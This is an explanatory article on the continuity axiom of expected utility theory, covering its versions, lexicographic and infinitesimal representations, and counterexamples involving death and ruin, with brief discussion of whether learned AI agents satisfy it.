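# Do learned AI agents' choices over gambles satisfy the continuity axiom?

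## What does the continuity axiom say about an agent's choices?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between options whose results depend on chance. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses as if it gave each possible outcome a number, called a utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they derived it from a handful of axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences.

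Suppose an agent ranks three options as best, middle and worst. The continuity axiom requires that some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good, for that agent, as the middle one.

### Gambles and mixtures

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. The usual technical term is "lottery". Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of a holiday with a 0.3 chance of grey weather and a 0.7 chance of sunshine. A sure thing is also a gamble, with a single outcome that has probability 1.

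Chance can also decide which gamble an agent gets to play. If L and N are gambles, the mixture αL + (1−α)N gives the agent either L, with probability α, or N, with probability 1−α. A gamble whose prizes are gambles is called a compound gamble. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a college football game in which the team first settles who starts at quarterback, then the two sides play, with odds that depend on who started.

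To reduce a compound gamble to a simple one, multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that end in the same outcome. Osborne and Rubinstein use two gambles over the result of a match. The first gives a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss. The second gives a 20% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 50% of a loss. If a fair coin decides between them, the overall chances are:

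- win: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40
- draw: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- loss: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

Expected utility theory treats the coin toss followed by the match as a single gamble with chances of 40%, 15% and 45%. This assumes that the agent doesn't care how many stages a gamble has, though somebody who enjoys suspense might. The section *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this assumption "no fun in gambling" and says that if an agent likes to gamble, the thrill should be included in the description of the outcomes.

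### The four axioms and the theorem

L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the agent strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M. If L ≽ M and M ≽ L, the agent is indifferent between them, written L ∼ M. The following four axioms apply to any gambles L, M and N.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, so that L ≽ M or M ≽ L or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
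- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not change which the agent prefers, so that for every α greater than 0 and at most 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1−α)N ≽ αM + (1−α)N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there is a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αL + (1−α)N ∼ M.

This is the exact-indifference version of continuity; other writers ask only for mixtures that bracket M from above and below.

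The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is a representation theorem, which means that it translates conditions on preferences into the existence of a numerical scale. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives it, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility:

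EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of L and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, the utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives numbers that describe the same agent.

One direction of the "if and only if" is unsurprising, since any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the four axioms. The theorem is famous for the other direction, that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, even if it has never computed an expected value.

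### An example with three sums of money

Suppose an agent prefers more money to less and must choose between $20 for sure and a gamble that pays $30 with probability α and $10 otherwise. When α is 1, the gamble always pays $30, so the agent takes the gamble. When α is 0, it always pays $10, so the agent takes the $20. As α falls from 1 to 0, the agent's choice switches at some point from the gamble to the $20.

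The proof in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents derives the flip, at a single switching point, without continuity, using only completeness, transitivity and a preference for larger chances of the better outcome. Continuity adds that the agent is indifferent at that point. The switching point must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the agent has a definite preference at 0 and at 1.

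The value of α at which the agent is indifferent is its indifference probability. Suppose that it is 60%. Set the utility of $30 at 1 and the utility of $10 at 0, as the theorem permits. The utility of $20 then has to equal that of the mixture which matches it:

u($20) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of the middle outcome equals the indifference probability. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this way of measuring preference in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between going to Bangkok for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for her.

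The agent's three utilities determine choices it has not yet faced. A coin toss between $20 and $10 has utility 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent must be indifferent between that toss and a 30% chance of $30 with $10 otherwise. A coin toss between $30 and $10 has utility 0.5, so the agent must prefer a sure $20, which has utility 0.6.

A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average payout, would be indifferent at 50%, since half of $30 plus half of $10 is $20. The agent that is indifferent at 60% is risk-averse, because it values a certain $20 the same as a gamble that pays 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $10 = $22 on average. Continuity requires only that some indifference probability exist, so it allows risk aversion and even an indifference probability of 1% or 99.99%.

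Osborne and Rubinstein describe an agent with no such number, a pessimist who ranks every gamble by its worst possible outcome. For the pessimist, any mixture with some chance of $10 is as bad as a sure $10. The pessimist therefore prefers a sure $20 to a 60% chance of $30, and even to a 99.9999% chance, but switches to preferring the $30 when its chance reaches 100%, without being indifferent at any probability.

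The pessimist also violates independence, though, so it is a slightly imperfect example of an agent that violates continuity. It is indifferent between a sure $20 and a gamble that gives $30 with probability 60% and $20 otherwise, because the worst outcome of both is $20. Independence requires it to prefer the gamble, since the two options differ only in the 60% part, where the gamble is better.

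Lexicographic preferences isolate the failure. An agent has lexicographic preferences when it ranks options by one standard first and lets a second standard count only to break exact ties. The name comes from the dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and turns to the second only where the first letters agree. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, give the example of an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and, among gambles with equal probability of ruin, maximises expected wealth. Let the three outcomes be $30, $20 and ruin:

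- If α is below 1, the mixture of $30 and ruin carries some risk of ruin and the sure $20 carries none, so the investor strictly prefers the $20.
- If α equals 1, neither option risks ruin and $30 is more than $20, so the investor strictly prefers the $30.

No value of α makes the investor indifferent. Yet this investor can compare any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and satisfies independence, so continuity is the only one of the four axioms that fails. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models on the same four axioms, describes continuity as the condition that rules out lexicographic preferences.

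### Small changes in probability

The continuity axiom concerns small changes in probability, not small changes in the amount of money. As Levin explains, if an agent prefers one gamble to another, continuity implies that it will still prefer a gamble sufficiently close to the first. The agent with the 60% indifference probability prefers a sure $30 to a sure $20. If the $30 option instead offers a 99% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $10, its utility drops from 1 to 0.99, which is still well above the 0.6 utility of the sure $20. The agent keeps this preference until the chance of $10 reaches 40%. For the ruin-averse investor, by contrast, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is enough to reverse the choice.

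Preferences can be smooth in amounts without being smooth in probabilities, and the reverse is also possible. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* describes a decision-maker who prefers more lifetime income to less when outcomes are certain. Income varies smoothly, but this person's preferences over gambles might not be continuous. He or she might refuse any gamble with some chance of a lifetime income of zero, however small that chance and however high the income otherwise.

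Conversely, an agent can satisfy the continuity axiom even if its utility for money is not smooth. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes Chris, who really wants a toy that costs $30 and would also quite like one that costs $20. With $29, Chris would accept a coin toss that either wins $1 or loses $9, because winning buys the first toy and losing still leaves enough for the second. Chris's utility for money is not smooth around $30, but Chris maximises expected utility and so satisfies the continuity axiom for every triple of outcomes. This would be true even if the utility function jumped at $30, because the expected utility of a mixture still changes gradually as its probabilities change.

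### Preferences of a learned agent

The four axioms are not limited to humans. A learned agent is a system whose choices come from training rather than hand-written rules. One kind is the language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which can answer when someone describes two gambles and asks it to pick one. Another is the reinforcement-learning policy, a mapping from situations to actions that a training procedure adjusts by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

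One can reasonably ask whether such a system prefers anything, but decision theorists disagree about what preference is even in people. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, holds that preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The completeness axiom is almost guaranteed to hold if preferences are dispositions to choose, since an agent offered two options has to take one. If preferences are judgements, completeness is a substantial demand, because an agent may have no view about how two very different options compare.

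The behavioural reading is attractive for learned agents because it avoids questions about whether they are conscious or feel pleasure. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) adopted it for this reason in *AI Revealed Preferences*, which tested 20 language models and counted as a preference any stable disposition to choose one thing over another. They also separated revealed preferences from stated ones, where a model only reports what it would like and its answer has no consequences. In their experiments, the model had to carry out the task it picked. For example, a model that chose the longer of two lists to alphabetise then had to alphabetise it.

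Those choices were between tasks, not gambles, so the results don't bear directly on continuity. They do show that a single choice is poor evidence of a preference, in the sense of a disposition that appears as a pattern over many choices. Several of the models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the question, so Wang and colleagues had to randomise the order and correct for this bias statistically.

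On the behavioural reading, saying that a learned agent has a utility of 0.6 for $20 summarises how it chooses. The claim does not imply that the number 0.6 appears anywhere inside the system, or that the system wants money. It also does not imply that the agent's aims are good, because the axioms constrain only how its choices fit together. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train language models, but adds that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function.

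Levin says the theorem is striking for anyone who accepts the axioms as a description of how people "should (or do) behave". Evidence on human choice shows that how people should behave and how they do behave can differ widely. Osborne and Rubinstein report the answers of 7,932 students to two questions. One offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The other offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. Each option in the first question is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the second and a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires an agent with strict preferences to favour the same sum both times. About 51% of the students did. Another 44% chose the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second. Osborne and Rubinstein count themselves in this second group and say that nothing is wrong with its members.

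That experiment concerns independence, but what an agent should do and what it does can also differ for continuity. Arguments about whether an agent ought to satisfy the axiom are mainly about extreme outcomes and what an agent stands to lose by violating it. Whether trained agents do satisfy it depends on what training rewards, and has to be measured. The arguments would help predict the agents' behaviour only if violating the axiom led to losses that training penalised. Otherwise, a learned agent might violate the axiom despite having every reason to satisfy it, or satisfy it even though no good argument supports it.

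## Which versions of the axiom are there, and what fails without it?

The continuity axiom has several versions, and the ruin-averse investor violates the exact-indifference version. Another version requires only that one mixture be better than the middle option and another be worse. Others put a condition on whole sets of probabilities, and one doesn't use mixtures at all. The versions about mixtures are equivalent for an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. But an agent that violates independence, as many people do, can satisfy one of these versions and violate another.

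### Three versions about mixtures

Two of the versions apply whenever L ≻ M ≻ N:

- Archimedean version: there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αL + (1−α)N ≻ M and M ≻ βL + (1−β)N.
- Exact-indifference version: αL + (1−α)N ∼ M for some such α.

The word "Archimedean" comes from a property of ordinary numbers. However small a positive number is, enough copies of it add up to more than 1. Similarly, the Archimedean version requires that, however bad N is, the agent still prefers L to M when L carries a small enough chance of N.

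The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor introduced the closed-set version in 1953. For any three gambles L, M and N, in any order of preference, it concerns two sets of probabilities α from 0 to 1. The first contains every α at which the mixture αL + (1−α)N is at least as good as M, and the second contains every α at which M is at least as good as the mixture. An α at which the agent is indifferent belongs to both. The axiom requires both sets to be closed: if numbers in a set get closer and closer to a limit, the limit must be in the set too. For example, a closed set that contains 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on must also contain 1.

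The ruin-averse investor fails this test. Let L be $30, M be $20 and N be ruin. The investor finds the $20 at least as good as the mixture when α is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 or any other value below 1, but not when α is 1 and the mixture is a sure $30.

In the lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) explains why Herstein and Milnor wrote the axiom this way. Other mathematical treatments of continuity begin by defining when two gambles are close. The closed-set version uses only what it means for two probabilities to be close, which everybody already understands.

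### Why the three agree under independence

Independence implies that if L ≻ N, the agent always prefers a larger chance of L, with N otherwise. For example, a 30% chance of L is equivalent to a coin toss between a 60% chance of L and N for certain. The coin toss replaces half of the 60% gamble with N, which is worse than that gamble, so the agent prefers the 60% chance to the 30% chance. The same reasoning applies to any two percentages.

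As α rises from 0 to 1, then, the agent's preference can switch only once, from M to the mixture, at a turning point α\*.

Suppose the Archimedean version holds. If the mixture at α\* were better than M, the agent could add a small chance of N and still have something better than M. But adding N lowers the chance of L below α\*, where the mixture is worse than M, so the mixture at α\* is not better than M. The same argument with L in place of N shows that it is not worse. By completeness, the agent is indifferent between the mixture at α\* and M, as the exact-indifference version requires.

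Suppose instead that the exact-indifference version holds, so the agent is indifferent between M and the mixture at α\*. A slightly larger chance of L then gives a mixture better than M, and a slightly smaller chance gives a worse one, as the Archimedean version requires. The two sets in Herstein and Milnor's version are the intervals from α\* to 1 and from 0 to α\*, which are closed because they include their endpoints.

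Uyanik and Khan (2021) prove a more general equivalence in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*. They replace independence with a weaker condition, convexity, which requires that if two gambles are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two.

### What happens without independence

Uyanik and Khan show that if an agent satisfies completeness and transitivity but not independence, the closed-set version still implies the other two. The converse fails for an agent that cares only whether ruin is possible. This agent is indifferent among all gambles with no chance of ruin, and among all gambles with some chance of it. Because it has only two levels of preference, it never ranks three gambles L ≻ M ≻ N, so it trivially satisfies the Archimedean and exact-indifference versions. It violates the closed-set version because it considers certain ruin as good as any mixture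 of $20 and ruin in which the chance of $20 is below 1, but worse than a sure $20.

A ranking with three levels can satisfy the exact-indifference version but not the Archimedean version. Suppose an agent ranks the best prize for certain at the top, the worst prize for certain at the bottom, and all other gambles equally, in between. Any mixture that gives both the best and the worst prize some chance is exactly as good as a middling gamble, so the exact-indifference version holds. No such mixture is better than a middling gamble, so the Archimedean version fails. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, use a similar three-level ranking to separate exact indifference from a slightly stronger form of the Archimedean version.

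Uyanik and Khan avoid the problem by also requiring that whenever L ≻ N, some third option ranks strictly between them. Exact indifference then implies the Archimedean version even without independence. An agent that satisfies independence always meets this requirement, because it ranks a coin toss between L and N below L and above N.

An agent that satisfies the Archimedean version but not exact indifference has much stranger preferences, because near some probability it must switch infinitely often between preferring the mixture and preferring M, without ever being indifferent. Ghosh and colleagues construct such a case with points in a plane instead of gambles, where a mixture is a weighted average of two points. Along one edge, from 0 to 1, each point at a rational number has that number as its value, and each point at an irrational number has value 0. Elsewhere in the plane, a point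 has the irrational value sin(1/2), about 0.48. The ends of the edge have values 0 and 1, and points between them have values both above and below sin(1/2), but none matches it exactly because every value on the edge is rational.

Such preferences are unlikely in practice. An agent that always prefers a larger chance of the better of two gambles has a single turning point, so the argument from the previous section of the proof applies to it. Any such agent therefore satisfies both bracketing and exact indifference or neither, even if it violates independence in other ways.

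### What happens without completeness

An agent that cannot compare every pair of gambles can also satisfy one version of the axiom and violate another. Suppose an agent judges gambles by average wealth and average safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and ranks one gamble above another only if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. Let L score 1 on both, let M score 0 for wealth and 1 for safety, and let N score 0 on both, so that L ≻ M ≻ N. A mixture with a 99% chance of L and a 1% chance of N scores 0.99 on each scale. That is higher than M on wealth but lower on safety, so the agent can't rank the two. The same is true of every mixture that gives both L and N some chance, so no such mixture is better than M and the Archimedean version fails.

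This agent still satisfies independence and the closed-set version, but it could not also satisfy the Archimedean version. According to Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, the economist Juan Dubra proved the following result for gambles over finitely many prizes. If an agent has transitive preferences, satisfies independence and both of these versions, and strictly prefers at least one gamble to another, then it can compare every pair of gambles. Galaabaatar and colleagues prove that the same conclusion follows without independence.

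The choice of version matters a great deal to an author who wants to allow gaps in an agent's preferences, meaning pairs of gambles the agent cannot compare. The closed-set version, which is Herstein and Milnor's axiom, allows these gaps and is fairly robust to rewording. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) proves that, under independence, this axiom is equivalent to both a weaker and a stronger version, whether or not the agent can compare every pair.

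### Monotone continuity

The versions so far assume that the probabilities in every gamble are known. Monotone continuity applies when an agent chooses between actions without being told the probabilities of the events, such as rain, that determine their results. Villegas introduced it in 1964 for judgements about which of two events is more likely, and the economist Kenneth Arrow adapted it to choices a few years later.

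Arrow's version concerns an agent that prefers action a to action b, and a series of events, each contained in the one before, such that no possibility belongs to all of them. For example, if someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and counts the tosses, the events could be "more than 1 toss", "more than 2 tosses", "more than 3 tosses" and so on. Suppose action a is changed so that it leads to some fixed outcome, however bad, if the event occurs. Far enough along the series, the agent must still prefer the changed a to b. If b is changed this way instead, the agent must still prefer a to the changed b.

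The ruin-averse investor violates this condition because it prefers $30 to $20 but will not accept $30 with ruin after more than a thousand tosses, or even more than a million.

Monotone continuity is mainly used to rule out cases where the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes don't add up to the probability that one of them occurs. For example, someone might believe that a draw is equally likely to produce any positive whole number. Each number must then have probability 0, since any positive probability, repeated without end, would add up to more than 1. The probabilities therefore add up to 0, although some number is certain to come up. The event "the number is greater than n" also has probability 1 for every n, even though no number is greater than every n. Villegas proved that an agent's probabilities are free of this mismatch, or "countably additive", if and only if its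 judgements satisfy monotone continuity. *Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (2020), which presents Villegas's theorem, points out that monotone continuity, unlike Herstein and Milnor's axiom, does not use the interval from 0 to 1.

Monotone continuity can't replace the other versions, because every agent, including the ruin-averse investor, satisfies it when there are only finitely many possibilities. In that case, a shrinking series of events with no possibility common to all of them reaches the empty event after finitely many steps.

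### Where the representation proof uses continuity

Denti's proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs the utility scale in three steps, and only one of them needs continuity.

With finitely many outcomes, there is always a best outcome B and a worst outcome W. Assume B ≻ W. Independence ensures that no gamble is better than B or worse than W. The first step is that a larger chance of B is always better, which also follows from independence.

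The second step finds an indifference probability for every gamble M. It uses the two sets from the closed-set version. The first set contains the probabilities α at which αB + (1−α)W is at least as good as M, and the second contains those at which M is at least as good as the mixture. Neither set is empty, because 1 is in the first and 0 is in the second. Completeness puts every α in at least one of the sets, and continuity makes both sets closed. Two closed, non-empty sets can't cover the interval from 0 to 1 without sharing a point. At a shared point the agent is indifferent between the mixture and M. The first step shows that there is only one such point, and the proof sets u(M) equal to it. A better gamble has a higher indifference probability, so u ranks gambles as the agent does.

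The third step shows that u is linear in probabilities, meaning that the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. By the second step,

L ∼ u(L)B + (1−u(L))W

M ∼ u(M)B + (1−u(M))W

Now mix L and M in proportions λ and 1−λ. Independence allows the agent to swap each of them for its matching mixture of B and W without making the whole better or worse. The result contains only B and W, and the total chance of B is λu(L) + (1−λ)u(M). That number is therefore the indifference probability of λL + (1−λ)M, which gives

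u(λL + (1−λ)M) = λu(L) + (1−λ)u(M)

Any gamble is a mixture of its outcomes, so repeating this step yields the expected-utility formula.

Suppose an agent values a sure $20 exactly as much as a 60% chance of $30 with $10 otherwise. We can find its utility for a gamble that gives $30 with probability 25%, $20 with probability 50% and $10 with probability 25% by replacing the $20 with that mixture. The chance of $30 becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, so the gamble's utility is 0.55 on a scale where $10 has utility 0 and $30 has utility 1.

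The independence axiom can be weakened somewhat if continuity is assumed in its closed-set version. Qin and Shubik (2015) restate the axioms that Herstein and Milnor used, in which independence is very weak: if an agent is indifferent between two gambles, it must stay indifferent after each is mixed half and half with the same third gamble. This axiom doesn't cover strict preferences or other proportions, such as a 10% mixture. Roughly, repeated halving produces quarters, eighths and so on, and the closed-set version of continuity fills in the proportions between them. Denti calls the resulting proof much harder, and his own uses the full independence axiom.

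### Utility as an ordered list

The second step fails for the ruin-averse investor. When B is $30, W is ruin and M is a sure $20, one of the two sets contains only 1 and the other contains every number below 1. Together they cover the interval but share no point, so M has no indifference probability. The other two steps still hold wherever indifference probabilities exist.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what replaces the single utility scale when an agent violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which applies his theorem to reinforcement learning, states that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be given a list of one or more utilities such that the agent ranks gambles by averaging each entry and comparing the averages lexicographically. In a lexicographic comparison, later entries matter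 only when all earlier ones tie. An agent whose lists have one entry satisfies continuity, so an agent that violates continuity needs at least two.

The investor needs two. Let the first entry be −1 for ruin and 0 for anything else, and let the second be the number of dollars, counting ruin as $0. Consider three gambles:

| Gamble | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for certain | 0 | 20 |
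| 99% chance of $30, 1% chance of ruin | −0.01 | 29.7 |
| 99% chance of $20, 1% chance of ruin | −0.01 | 19.8 |

The investor chooses the sure $20 because it is better on the first entry, so the extra $9.70 that the second gamble offers on average doesn't affect the choice. The two risky gambles tie on the first entry, so the investor takes the one with more money.

The investor's preferences still satisfy independence because mixing gambles averages their entries. If the investor mixes each of two gambles half and half with the same third gamble, the difference between the two halves in every entry. They still first differ at the same entry, and the same gamble is ahead there.

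The investor's refusal at every positive chance of ruin needs a second number, because a single number with a finite penalty for ruin would make some of these gambles acceptable. Suppose that each dollar is worth 1 and ruin is worth minus a million. An agent with these values accepts a gamble between $30 and ruin, instead of a sure $20, once the chance of ruin falls below about 1 in 100,000. A larger finite penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

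According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in the 1947 edition of their book. Hausner's theorem shows that an agent satisfying the other three axioms can violate continuity only through lexicographic utility.

### Infinitesimal numbers

A second way to describe such preferences still assigns each gamble a single number, but draws it from a number system that includes infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, adding up any finite number of copies of ε gives less than 1, so such a system lacks the Archimedean property.

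The economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, uses the smallest such system that also contains the ordinary numbers and allows the usual arithmetic. Its members are all the results of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing ordinary numbers and ε. Their order is in effect lexicographic. The number with the larger ordinary part is larger, so 3 + ε is larger than 2 + 5ε. If the ordinary parts are equal, the multiples of ε decide, then the multiples of ε², and so on.

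This system can represent the ruin-averse investor. Let ruin be worth −1 and each dollar be worth ε. A sure $20 is then worth 20ε, and the gamble with a 1% chance of ruin is worth −0.01 + 29.7ε, which is less because ε is infinitesimal. Hammond (1997) notes in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games* that several economists had used infinitesimals in utility theory since 1960.

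Hammond's own proposal instead gives outcomes ordinary utilities and lets probabilities be infinitesimal. His reason comes from game theory, where a player's best move often depends on what would happen if an opponent made a mistake to which the theory assigns probability zero. The usual rule for updating probabilities divides by the probability of what has happened, so it is undefined after such a mistake. Giving the mistake an infinitesimal probability avoids this problem, and expected utilities then contain infinitesimals too.

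Suppose that $30, $20 and $10 have utilities 1, 0.6 and 0. A gamble that gives $30 with probability ε and $20 otherwise has expected utility

ε × 1 + (1−ε) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4ε

Hammond's agent prefers this gamble to a sure $20, but it prefers any outcome whose ordinary utility is above 0.6, even by a trillionth, to the gamble. If the gamble is mixed with a sure $10, and the chance of the gamble is an ordinary number below 1, such as 0.999, the agent prefers a sure $20 to the mixture. The exact-indifference version therefore fails if α has to be an ordinary number. If α can come from Hammond's larger system, the agent is indifferent when α is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4ε), which is infinitesimally below 1.

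Hammond's case differs from Hausner's. The ruin-averse investor violates continuity when the probabilities are ordinary numbers. Hammond assumes the usual axiom for such gambles, so his agent departs from it only when offered infinitesimal odds. An agent can therefore use infinitesimals in its reasoning without making any unusual choice between ordinary gambles.

### A certainty bonus

The continuity axiom can fail even when only a few dollars are at stake, although the best-known violations involve death, ruin or infinite rewards. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its expected payoff in dollars, plus a $20 bonus if the outcome is certain. It values a sure $100 at $120, a sure $90 at $110 and a sure $0 at $20, so it ranks $100 above $90 and $90 above $0.

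Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability α and $0 otherwise. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome is uncertain and the agent values the gamble at 100 × α, which is less than 100. For example, it values a 99.99% chance of $100 at 99.99. It values a sure $90 at 110, so it prefers the sure $90 to all of these gambles, and both the Archimedean and the exact-indifference versions fail. The closed-set version also fails, because the sure $90 is at least as good as the gamble at every α below 1 but not at α = 1.

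The failure is limited to sure amounts close to $100. A sure $70 is worth 90 to the agent, the same as a 90% chance of $100. Sure amounts below $80 have an indifference probability, but those from $80 up to $100 have none, because the bonus makes them worth at least 100.

This agent also violates independence. It prefers a sure $90, worth 110, to a 95% chance of $100, worth 95. If each option is mixed half and half with $0, the choice is between a 50% chance of $90, worth 45, and a 47.5% chance of $100, worth 47.5, and the agent now prefers the $100 gamble. Many of Osborne and Rubinstein's students made the same kind of switch, and a large enough certainty bonus would explain it. The bonus also makes the agent prefer a sure $0, worth 20, to a 10% chance of $100, worth 10, even though the gamble can't lose money.

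The agent violates independence, so Hausner's theorem doesn't apply to it. It ranks every gamble by a single ordinary number, so its preferences aren't lexicographic. It violates continuity because that number jumps from almost 100 to 120 when the chance of $100 reaches 1. The ruin-averse investor violates continuity for a different reason, which is that no single ordinary number can represent its preferences.

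The jump disappears if the bonus grows steadily from $0 to $20 as the probability of the most likely outcome rises from 99.99% to 100%. The value of a gamble then changes gradually with its probabilities, so the agent satisfies all three versions of the axiom that concern mixtures. For example, it is indifferent between a sure $90 and about a 99.995% chance of $100. It still violates independence. Its choices can differ from the original agent's only when some outcome has a probability strictly between 99.99% and 100%, so an observer would need to test gambles in that range to tell the two agents apart.

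## Do death, ruin and infinite stakes refute the axiom?

A certainty bonus violates the continuity axiom even over sums as small as $90 and $100, but hardly anyone would call it a reasonable way to value money. Economists and philosophers take other counterexamples more seriously. These involve outcomes so bad that it seems sensible to refuse any risk of them for an ordinary gain, or so good that it seems sensible to refuse to give up any chance of them for one. If such refusals are rational, rationality doesn't require continuity.

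### A dollar, a cent and death

Most people prefer $1 to one cent, and one cent to death. The continuity axiom therefore requires that there be some chance of death at which they find a gamble between $1 and death exactly as good as a sure cent. If they also satisfy independence, they must prefer the gamble at any lower chance of death. Anyone who thinks that no chance of death, however small, is worth an extra 99 cents violates the axiom.

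"No chance" includes very small chances. Suppose a person gets the dollar unless a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row, in which case they die. The probability of death is about 1 in 10³⁰, but someone who violates the axiom in this way still has to take the cent instead.

Stefánsson traces the counterexample to *Games and Decisions*, the 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. They hesitated to call it irrational to refuse the gamble. They took comfort that applications of the theory rarely include death as an outcome, and that a more complicated utility theory remains available without the axiom. That theory was Hausner's, then three years old. Suppes (1955) reported in *Decision Processes* that Robert Thrall had already weakened the axioms further and applied lists of utilities to games.

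Arrow's monotone continuity axiom raises the same difficulty. Because one cent is better than nothing, the axiom requires an agent to prefer one cent with a small enough chance of death to no money and no risk. Chichilnisky (2009) recounts in *The topology of fear* that Arrow granted this might sound outrageous at first.

The worst outcome can also be a disaster for everybody. Stefánsson imagines a social planner who can keep a fantastic state of society or gamble on a marginally better one, in which one more person lives for one more happy minute. If the gamble fails, humanity goes extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule, "maxipok", of maximising the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. A planner who follows this rule refuses the gamble however small the risk of extinction, which violates continuity.

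All these cases challenge the part of the Archimedean version that requires an agent to accept a small enough chance of the worst outcome. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* challenges the other part, using an extremely good outcome. If somebody prefers immortality to green socks and green socks to red ones, the axiom requires them to prefer green socks to at least one gamble that gives immortality with positive probability and red socks otherwise. The post's author doubts that a rational person must give up a real chance of immortality over the colour of socks.

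### Everyday risks of death

The usual reply is that people run small risks of death for small gains all the time. In Stefánsson's example, somebody crosses a street, realises that a £5 note has fallen on the other side, and goes back for it despite the traffic. Francis similarly argues in *Summary* that although a car might kill you as you walk to the shops, it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper.

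Economists measure such trades by the extra pay people want for an extra risk. Chanel and Chichilnisky describe this as how expected utility theory values life. Suppose workers will accept an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of death for $100 and no less. A group of 100,000 such workers would receive $10 million in total, and on average one of them would die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a rate of exchange for small risks, and doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

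Dividing a gain by $10 million gives the largest chance of death that a person should accept for it at this rate:

| Gain | Largest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $5 | 1 in 2 million |
| 99 cents | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 cent | 1 in 1 billion |

In the choice between a sure cent and a gamble on $1 or death, the indifference probability is therefore about 99.99999%, which continuity permits.

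The calculation assumes that people apply the same rate to a cent as to $100, but the workers' choices show only that they will run some risk for $100. This is evidence that people don't refuse additional risk for every sum, as the ruin-averse investor does with ruin, but they might still refuse it when the gain is trivial. Chichilnisky describes someone who won't accept any chance of death to get one cent instead of half a cent, but might accept a small chance of death for a billion dollars, or take a dangerous medicine that could cure an otherwise incurable cancer. Stefánsson also finds it too extreme to say that no improvement, however large, could justify some risk of catastrophe. Anyone who holds the more moderate position has to explain where between a cent and a billion dollars the refusal ends, and the philosopher Larry Temkin exploits this weakness in his chain argument.

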